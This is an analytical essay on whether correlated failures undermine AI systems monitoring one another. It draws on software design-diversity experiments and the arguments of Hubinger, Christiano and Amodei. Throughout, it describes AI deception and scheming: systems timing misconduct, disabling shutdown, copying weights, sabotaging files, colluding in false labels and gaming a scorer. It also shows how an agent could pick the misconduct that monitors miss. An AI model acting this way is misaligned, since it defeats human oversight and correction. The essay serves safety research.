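A system that acts on its own goals might not need an outside trigger to fail. Race T struck when its spores arrived, and the plants had no control over the timing. An AI system that wanted to avoid correction could behave well until it judged that misconduct would succeed. Its good record would then be even weaker evidence of safety than the harvests of the 1960s were, because the system would have produced it on purpose. Claude Opus 4 behaved better in runs that it took for tests, which gives some reason for this worry.

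To act at the same time, AI systems with similar goals would also need a signal they could all observe, such as news that a government planned to shut some of them down. The funds of 2007 are the nearest precedent because they all saw prices fall and each sold to protect itself. Unlike corn plants and crashed computers, they were also making decisions. But the funds did not care whether the others succeeded or failed, whereas AI systems might have reasons to help or expose one another.

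The comparison is weakest on recovery. Farmers replaced the corn and staff deleted the faulty CrowdStrike file, and neither could act to prevent its removal. In simulations, AI models have disabled shutdown mechanisms and copied another model's weights to a different server. If a system did this outside a simulation, people could lose the main advantage of uniformity, which is that one repair fixes every copy. They would then need an alternative without the flaw. Farmers had one in 1971, seed with normal cytoplasm, but only as much as the seed companies had managed to produce.

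## What would it take to make AI systems fail independently?

Seed with normal cytoplasm was useful in 1971 because it lacked the flaw that had made the rest of the crop vulnerable. A developer who keeps a second AI system as a backup or monitor likewise needs one that doesn't fail when the first does. Software engineers have been trying to build such systems since the 1970s, and their best-known experiment shows how hard it is.

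### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million more tests.

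The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. In their first analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities.

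Even so, when one of these programs failed, another chosen at random gave the right result about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the frontier judge models that Hossain and colleagues tested. This difference is partly because the programs failed far less often than the judge models did.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the technique, and three of his former students rejected the result. They called the programming process casual, the testing inadequate and the task too small. In their own experiment, pairs of programmers had written six flight-control programs, each in a different language. The 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included only one identical pair.

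Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answer that counting identical faults is not enough to show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. This had happened in their experiment, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the code. They also note that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

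Knight and Leveson's best evidence is a later NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which also found that the programs did not fail independently. The study used a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. That makes it hard to blame the original result on careless programming. But all of these experiments used students and fairly small programs, and Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the task they had tested.

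Using separate versions still reduced failures. A single program failed on about 0.07 per cent of tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 0.004 per cent, nearly twenty times less often. A vote among independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed about thirty times less often still. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the field by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), also concludes that diversity can be expected to improve reliability, but that there is no agreement on how much.

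Some engineers have used two versions of a program without voting. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, leaving the crew to follow backup procedures. Swedish railway engineers designed signals to turn red if two programs disagreed. AI developers could similarly pause an agent and call a person when two monitors disagree. This works only if pausing is safe, and it gives no protection when both monitors make the same mistake.

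Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but language models have made it much cheaper, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it. But if one model writes every version, they may all contain the model's misconceptions.

### Making systems differ on purpose

Developers can isolate their teams and hope that the results differ, or they can tell each team to use a different method. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky (1999), in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, presume that the second approach, "forced" diversity, is better. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, supplied the theory by extending Eckhardt and Lee's model to two methods, A and B:

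P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B,

where θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that programs written by each method fail on a given input. As noted earlier, the covariance can be negative, and the pair then does better than independent programs would.

Suppose an AI agent is equally likely to lie in its messages or sabotage files. One monitor reads the messages and another inspects the files. Each is good at catching one kind of misconduct and poor at catching the other. The table gives the probability of a miss, assuming that chance alone decides whether each monitor catches a particular lie or act of sabotage.

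| | Lies | Sabotage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message reader | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| One file inspector | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Two message readers | 0.0004 | 0.0324 | 0.0164 |
| One of each | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |

Two monitors with the same average miss rate and independent failures would miss together 1 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as the mixed pair. The mixed pair is also harder to exploit. An agent that knew it faced two message readers would choose sabotage and escape both about 3 per cent of the time, but against the mixed pair neither choice gives it an advantage.

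Littlewood and Miller describe a software development method as a sequence of decisions, and show that methods with different decisions are likely to produce programs that behave differently. For certain systems that need only one working version, they also worked out the best way to divide the methods among the versions. They found no equally simple rule for systems that need two working versions out of three, so their results are more useful for monitors that can each raise an alarm on their own than for monitors that vote.

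Researchers have mostly found positive correlations between the errors of different language models, so replacing one general-purpose model with another is unlikely to make the errors negatively correlated. Giving the monitors different evidence seems more promising, because a deceptive message can then mislead only the monitors that read it.

### What another training run can fix

Training involves random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so a developer can train several different models on the same data by changing it. Cohen and colleagues worked out when this makes the models less likely to share an error.

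It helps when the error comes from the random choices. Let q be the probability that a single training run produces a model that gets a particular case wrong, and suppose q is below one half. Let ρ limit how often the model's answer would change if the developer kept the seed but drew a new dataset from the same source. For at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible datasets, the probability that k models trained with different seeds all get the case wrong is at most

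(2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, then for at least nine datasets in ten, five models would all be wrong at most 0.24 per cent of the time. A small ρ means that answers are consistent across datasets, but it still leads to varied models because the answer depends mainly on the seed. Each new seed therefore offers another chance to get it right.

Training with new seeds may not fix an error caused by a gap in the data, such as the small group of qualified people missing from the training sample described earlier. If a case makes up a fraction p of the source, a random sample of n examples will miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, however many models the developer trains on that sample. For a case that makes up 1 in 1,000 examples, cutting that probability to one in a million takes a sample of about 13,800. Cohen and colleagues prove that some problems require this kind of increase in data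 whatever the training method.

Dividing the data between models doesn't solve the problem of missing cases either. If two models each train on a separate 1,000 examples, the case is missing from both samples 13.5 per cent of the time, as often as from a single sample of 2,000. Dividing the data can reduce other shared errors, but each model then learns from fewer examples.

A shared base model causes a similar problem. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes any model fine-tuned from it fail on a certain case 90 per cent of the time, while the other base models cause no failures. The probability that five models fine-tuned from one base would all fail is about 0.06. With five separately trained bases, it is about 6 in a million. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't repair the blind spot.

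These theorems concern yes-or-no classification of randomly sampled examples, and Cohen and colleagues did not test them on language models. Leading developers already collect much of the public web, so many of their models' gaps probably come from what people have not written or what the developers' filters remove, and crawling more of the web would not fill those gaps.

### Which changes are worth paying for?

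The table ranks eight ways to make a second system different, from the largest likely effect to the smallest. The order is a judgement, because the evidence comes from experiments that used different models and measures of similarity.

| Change | Likely effect | Cost | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text with different content | Large | Very high: a new pretraining run | Controlled tests of conduct in small models |
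| Post-training | Large for conduct, small for knowledge | Moderate | Tests of conduct, mostly within one company |
| Base model | Moderate | Very high to build, low to rent | Tests of errors and hidden traits |
| Developer | Moderate | Low | Many tests, but several things change at once |
| Architecture | Uncertain | Very high | Indirect; the clearest tests used image networks |
| Jurisdiction | Usually small | Low | Only as part of a change of developer |
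| Random seed | Small | The cost of repeating that stage of training | Tests of hidden traits |
| Prompt or character | Small | Almost nothing | Tests of prompts |

Training text is the first thing to vary between systems, because Tice and colleagues greatly reduced their models' misaligned choices by changing a small part of it. However, they measured each model's behavior separately, not how often two models failed together. Post-training can also change behavior a lot, as Anthropic found when it trained a variant of Claude in environments that encouraged cheating, but it is less likely to give a monitor knowledge that its base model lacks.

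Renting another developer's model is the best value for a company that only wants a second monitor. It changes the base model, the post-training and some of the training text for little more than the price of the service. The gain is limited because models from different families still make substantially correlated errors. The company should also check that neither model was derived from the other.

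Choosing a model from another country seems to add little independence. In the 2026 fraud scenario, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 tampered with records about as often as the American models Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.4. Chinese and American developers also buy training material from some of the same suppliers. A foreign monitor could still help if a government ordered all domestic developers to make the same harmful change.

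Changing the random seed can weaken some links between models. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with Pythia models, far fewer students picked up a teacher's hidden preference when their starting weights and the order of their training text differed from the teacher's. But pretraining again with a new seed costs about as much as pretraining on new text, which could also fill gaps in the data.

Prompts are the easiest thing to change, but changing them appears to do the least. Asking for more creativity made little difference in Wenger and Kenett's tests, and asking judges to reason step by step didn't help in Kohli's. Assigning each monitor a different character, such as a suspicious accountant or a security engineer, might make it check for different things, but this can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

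### Are the safety techniques themselves independent?

Two well-separated models could still fail together if their developers relied on the same technique to make them safe. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses an AI model's ratings instead, guided by written principles.
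- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker model's labels to train a stronger one.
- Debate has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering finds the internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, and alters it.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict but pursue no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

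For each technique, Dung and Mai ask whether each of seven conditions could make it fail. The table gives their answers. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share a column because the answers for both are identical.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback, weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
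| Capabilities jump or become extreme | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Narrow bad training makes a model broadly misaligned | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Models generalise badly from safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

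The three cheapest techniques to adopt, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share five of the seven failure conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this to all three relying on the standard sequence of pretraining and post-training. Competition pushes developers towards cheap techniques, so rival companies may end up with the same weaknesses even if they never share data. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only one condition, bad generalisation from safety training, clearly affects both. But Dung and Mai say nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether developers can combine the two.

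They also argue that a less reliable technique can be the better addition if it fails in different conditions. Suppose the first technique fails with probability 0.1. If the second fails with probability 0.05 overall, but only when the first does, both fail with probability 0.05. If the second instead fails independently with probability 0.3, both fail with probability 0.03.

The answers in the table are exploratory judgements rather than measurements. Each condition counts equally, although some may be far more likely than others, and two techniques marked "yes" for the same condition might fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai also say that Scientist AI and amplification have the fewest failure modes, but their detailed discussion names four for amplification and only two for representation engineering.

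### Disclosure, testing and public money

A company choosing a second monitor needs to know how it is related to the first. The EU's summaries of training content help a little, since some developers named models whose outputs they had trained on. A fuller record would also name the monitor's base model, the judge models that rated its answers during training, and the suppliers of its training environments. Developers might resist publishing their suppliers' names, but they could give them in confidence to an auditor, who would report only whether two models shared a supplier.

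The company can't tell from two models' lineage how often they fail together, so it would also need to test them as a pair. It could plant several hundred acts of sabotage in realistic records and count how many both monitors missed. If none of 300 got past both monitors, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that the joint miss rate was below 1 in 100, provided the planted sabotage resembled the real thing. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 tests without a joint miss.

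No realistic amount of testing could prove that two AI monitors are independent enough to prevent a very rare catastrophe, though tests can reveal that they are dangerously alike. In aviation, for example, regulators require catastrophic failures to be so rare that engineers usually aim for fewer than one in a billion hours of operation. Showing this directly by testing a single system would take more than 300,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at such low failure rates.

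Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for ways their components could fail together and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the components different. An AI developer could do the same by collecting the sabotage that both monitors miss in tests and training only one of them to recognise it. Training both on the same examples could make them more alike, just as shared tests can make separate versions of a program more alike.

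Dung and Mai favour public funding for techniques that private companies have little reason to pursue. Scientist AI, for example, would probably produce less capable systems for the foreseeable future, so a company that adopted it would risk falling behind. A publicly funded project would face less pressure to compete. They also recommend keeping alternative techniques in reserve in case a serious flaw appears in the usual ones. The alternatives would have to be ready beforehand, because developing a new kind of system could take years.

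### When variety makes things worse

Adding a different system can also make people less safe. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can lower a system's reliability, because it adds components that may fail. Cohen and colleagues warn that seeking diversity for its own sake may only add wrong answers. People need models whose errors differ, and frequent disagreement between two models doesn't guarantee this.

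Suppose a good monitor misses 5 per cent of threats, a company adds two that each miss 30 per cent, and all three fail independently. If the company acts only when a majority raises the alarm, it will miss about 11 per cent of threats, more than twice as many as with the good monitor alone. If it investigates every alarm, it will miss only 0.45 per cent, but its staff will have to handle the false alarms from all three. A weak monitor that fails independently is therefore worth adding only if the company can investigate the extra alarms.

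The new system may also do harm itself. With access to a company's code and servers, it could sabotage them, and a less careful developer may have trained it. Companies can limit this danger by allowing it to read records and raise alarms but not to change anything. They can't do the same if the plan is to build more frontier systems that restrain one another in the outside world, because a system needs some power to resist another and could misuse that power.

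Money spent on variety also can't be spent on other safety work. Knight and Leveson complained that, with one exception, the university experiments on writing multiple versions of a program had not compared this approach with alternatives such as better testing or formal verification (checking a program by mathematical proof). AI developers face the same choice between paying for a second monitor and improving the first. A second monitor is the better purchase when it catches threats that the first would still miss if the same money were spent on improving it.

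## Does correlation defeat the mutual check or only weaken it?

Amodei thinks it would be unwise to rely on AI systems to keep one another in check as people do. He argues that people vary enormously, whereas AI developers share training and alignment techniques that may fail in a correlated way. The cost of training may also leave the world with only a few base models. Separately from correlation, he argues that if technology favours attack over defence, even a small number of misaligned systems might do great harm before well-behaved ones could stop them.

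Amodei says only that these things may happen. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the most capable systems would probably turn out alike.

### Hubinger's case for similar systems

Hubinger gave five reasons:

- Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so its developer can run many copies and fine-tune them for new jobs instead of training new systems from scratch.
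- Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to build a rival.
- Those that do build a rival, such as a government unwilling to depend on another country's AI, will copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is so expensive.
- Developers will use the first system to help build its successors, which will tend to have similar alignment.
- Less careful developers will enter the field as costs fall, but by then the leading systems will be far ahead of anything they can make.

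If he is right, aligned and misaligned systems will rarely exist at the same time. The mutual check needs aligned systems to oppose misaligned ones, so it would usually be either unnecessary, because all systems are aligned, or impossible, because none are. The alignment of the first advanced system would then be critical, because later systems would probably turn out the same way. Developers would have to align it from the start and could not count on correcting it afterwards.

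Some of his reasons have held up better than others. At least eleven companies now pretrain large general-purpose models, so the cost of training has not yet forced everyone to share one. But rivals copy methods and buy the same training environments. Amodei also writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next generation of models.

Today's models differ in how well aligned they are, even within one company, as Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise showed. Models with much in common can therefore still behave very differently, but this doesn't refute Hubinger, who was writing about more advanced systems.

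### Alike in what?

Hubinger published his argument on a forum for alignment researchers, where several readers objected that systems can be alike in one respect and not in others. One expected developers to use the same learning algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, and thought alignment would depend heavily on the fine-tuning. This reader still expected systems to be similarly aligned, but for a different reason, which was that people would work to align them all. Another reader also expected similar algorithms to produce different trained models, and thought other organisations would train their own systems once they saw the first had worked.

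Hubinger replied that some fine-tuning makes a model into a general system, and he expected developers to do this in much the same way. Other fine-tuning directs a system towards a task it can already do, and he did not expect this to change whether the system was aligned. The experiments on emergent misalignment are evidence against this second claim, but they used faulty examples, and ordinary fine-tuning may be less likely to make a model misaligned.

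Two misaligned systems might still have different goals. Hubinger thought that training favours goals that are simpler substitutes for what the developer wants, so repeated training runs would usually arrive at similar ones. This gets some support from research showing that, past a certain size, separately trained networks tend to make more similar predictions as they grow. But that research measured predictions on ordinary tasks, and two models could agree on those and still have different goals.

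One reader supported Hubinger with a comparison to fighter planes. Nearly all fighters were cloth-covered biplanes in the First World War and metal monoplanes in the Second, whichever country built them. Another reader pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two bomb designs at once because nobody was sure which would work better. AI developers might hedge similarly if they doubted their main method. The comparison to planes is also limited, because British and German fighters fought each other despite their similar designs.

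### Waiting for the right moment

People could still correct a shared flaw if one system revealed it early enough. Hubinger doubted that this would happen with deception. A lone deceptive system may have to act before it is ready, because its developer might replace it with a system that has other goals, or because another deceptive system might act first. Both risks matter less to deceptive systems that share a goal, so they can wait until they are likely to succeed together.

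The critic who had stressed fine-tuning answered that a system can be deceptive without being good at hiding it, so people would catch some of the early, clumsy ones. The critic gave a 90 per cent chance of a warning comparable to a crime, such as an AI system embezzling money, a 60 per cent chance of one that involved major damage, and a 20 per cent chance of a failed attempt to take over the world. In making these estimates, the critic assumed that AI would improve gradually and that nobody would have solved the problem by the time systems could do each kind of damage.

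A reader who sided with Hubinger compared the danger to a mutiny. Sailors planning one keep quiet until they have enough support, so the captain may get no warning even if discontent has grown slowly.

The Hugging Face attack partly supports the critic, since OpenAI's agents did real harm and people found out. But according to METR, the agents had no long-term plan and were interested only in the scorer, so the attack is weak evidence about whether systems with such a plan would reveal themselves too soon.

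### Christiano's cascade

AI systems could also fail together without sharing a design. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this might happen with influence-seeking systems. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well as long as good work is the best way to gain it. People may use other AI systems to detect and suppress influence-seeking, but those systems would need to understand more than the system they watched, and training could make them seek influence too.

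An influence-seeking system gains by behaving well while institutions are working. But once society depends on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many automated systems failed together, the system might do better by seizing influence after a collapse than by continuing to cooperate.

Christiano thinks the collapse would probably begin during a crisis, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail under the strain, putting other systems in situations unlike any they trained on, and those would start to fail too. Frightened people would make matters worse. He also warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for better protection.

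In Hubinger's account, systems fail together because developers built them alike. In Christiano's, one failure also helps cause the next, so even quite different systems could fail together if they depended on each other. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is below 1, a single initial failure leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − R)

failures. That is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, a single failure can spread through much of the network. Similar systems would probably have a higher R, because conditions that defeat one are likely to defeat the others. But buying from several developers would not lower R much if every system still relied on the others' outputs.

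### What a shared flaw removes

For one AI system to restrain another, it has to notice the misbehaviour, be willing to act, be able to act, and act in time. The table shows which of these steps would fail if all the systems had the same problem.

| Shared problem | Notice | Be willing | Be able | Act in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in knowledge | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| A value that favours the offender | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
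| The same trigger for misconduct | Usually works | May fail | Works | Works |
| A security hole | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Slow human approval | Works | Works | Works | May fail |

Monitors with the same gap in their knowledge might all miss sabotage that they would be willing to report. By contrast, the Claude judges that gave false labels to protect another model's refusal could recognise the refusal but did not report it. Models with the same trigger for misconduct could usually recognise that misconduct in each other, but might not report it because an investigation would expose them both.

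A monitor's ability to act depends partly on things outside the models. An attacker might disable several companies' monitors through a security flaw in software they all use. Even a varied set of monitors could fail if the response is too slow. Amodei imagines AI systems that work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. If a person took an hour to approve a response, a misbehaving system could do 10 to 100 hours of human work in that time.

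If the systems all succeed or fail together at even one step, most of the benefit of having several systems is lost. Suppose each of five systems completes each step with probability 0.9, so that it completes all four about 66 per cent of the time. If every step is independent, all five will fail to stop the misconduct about once in 200 cases. If they always notice or miss the misconduct together, but the other steps remain independent, they will all fail about once in ten cases, and perfecting the other three steps would hardly lower that rate.

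### One alarm or a majority

Whether correlation defeats the check also depends on how many systems have to work for the check to succeed. If people will act on any alarm, one working system is enough. If the systems have to resist an attack themselves, most of them may need to work.

The table gives the probability that a check by nine systems fails under the common-cause model introduced at the start. "Reliable" systems each fail 10 per cent of the time, and "unreliable" ones 40 per cent.

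| Share of each system's failures from a common cause | Reliable, one alarm enough | Reliable, majority needed | Unreliable, one alarm enough | Unreliable, majority needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000000001 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| All | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Correlation does the most damage where the check looked strongest. When one alarm is enough and the systems are reliable, a common cause behind just 1 per cent of failures makes the check a million times more likely to fail. But the check still works far better than a single system. With enough systems,

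P(check fails) ≈ β × P(one system fails),

where β is the share of failures that come from the common cause. If β is a tenth, having many systems is about ten times safer than having one. If it is a half, having many is only twice as safe. The benefit disappears completely only if every failure is shared.

When the systems are unreliable and a majority has to resist, the check fails about a quarter of the time whether none or half of the failures are shared. The main problem is how often each system fails, so making them more independent would hardly help.

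### Five replies to the objection

Defenders of the mutual check can point to evidence that correlation is only partial. In the 2026 fraud scenario, some models tampered with the records in nearly every run while others never did. Drexler argues that designers need only find some arrangement that works, so a few reliable dissenters might be enough if people listened to them.

Defenders of the mutual check can also point out that the systems work for different companies and governments. A model that served Google well would have good reason to expose sabotage by a rival's model. But this holds only if the model serves Google. If a shared flaw had given both models aims of their own, their owners' rivalry might no longer give either one a reason to expose the other.

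A third reply is that models with the same flaw may not act on it at the same time. Their triggers differ, and companies release new versions on different dates. If one model misbehaves months before the others, people can investigate while the rest are still behaving well.

People can then use what they learn from one model to inspect the others. Amodei argues for publishing problems so that other companies can watch for the same behaviour. This has worked at least once, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. Correlation makes these disclosures more valuable. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and half of that risk comes from a common cause. Once inspectors find the flaw in one model, the chance that a second model also has it rises from 10 to about 53 per cent.

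The last reply is that good alignment would be correlated too. In the earlier example of five models that should refuse to help build a weapon, correlation makes it more likely that all five refuse. Hubinger's argument implies the same, since he expects the systems to be all aligned or all misaligned. This matters most if a single misaligned system could cause a catastrophe. Amodei's worry about technology that favours attackers is therefore a reason to distrust the mutual check, but also a reason to prefer one well-tested design to many different ones.

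### Will the dissenters be there when it matters?

The critics' best answer to these replies is that monitors can do well on average and still miss the cases that matter. Suppose one act of misconduct in a thousand threatens human control, and a shared flaw makes every monitor miss acts of that kind. The monitors might still disagree usefully about the other 999. A tester who drew 300 acts at random would have only about a one-in-four chance of including at least one dangerous act. Christiano's cascade would be even harder to test for, because it begins in conditions the systems have not encountered before.

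Similar systems might also change their behaviour at the same point. In Christiano's account, any influence-seeking system that recognises society can no longer recover has a new reason to stop cooperating, and several could recognise it at once. Amodei thinks hidden problems are especially likely to appear as AI systems become more powerful than people, because the systems will then have many more ways to act and to hide what they do. If rival models reached that stage within a few months of each other, their earlier disagreements would be a poor guide to what they would do next.

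Defenders might reply that some models would reach that stage later than others, but if the gap were long, the models still behaving well might be too weak to stop the most advanced one. Hubinger expected less advanced systems to be too weak to threaten humanity, and the same weakness might prevent them from protecting it. They could still raise an alarm, so a long gap would do most harm where the check depends on AI systems resisting one another directly.

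Early warnings also have limits. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that alignment would be comparatively easy if developers only had to train away misbehaviour they could readily detect. In that case, a warning about one model helps because other developers then know what to look for. It helps much less if the flaw doesn't show in the model's behaviour until people can no longer correct it.

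### Conditions for defeat

How far correlation undermines the check depends on what the systems share and on what people could do without them.

| | Decisive | Serious | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures in common, in dangerous situations | Nearly all | Large, but some systems still dissent | Small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Systems able to respond | All share the failing step | Most share it | Several complete every step |
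| Recovery after a joint failure | Impossible | Slow or costly | Quick |
| Other safeguards | All depend on similar AI systems | Some work independently | People can detect and stop the misconduct themselves |

Correlation defeats the mutual check if the systems share nearly all their failures, because a second system would then catch almost nothing the first one missed. Whether that leads to catastrophe depends on the other safeguards and on whether recovery is possible. Correlation matters little if one lapse is enough to cause irreversible harm, because even fully independent systems could not undo it.

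Under Hubinger's assumptions, the objection is decisive, because all the systems would be misaligned and would wait to act until people could no longer recover. Under Christiano's, it is serious at first and becomes decisive once society depends too heavily on AI. Amodei makes a weaker claim, saying only that alignment techniques may fail together. The critic who expected early warnings and differences in fine-tuning would have less reason to worry, provided people acted on the warnings.

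People could make the objection less serious without changing the models. If hospitals, power grids and armed forces could run for a time without AI, a joint failure would be easier to survive. Systems waiting until nobody could recover would also have to wait longer. Christiano warns that reducing society's dependence on AI would take a deliberate, large-scale effort, which might be very expensive.
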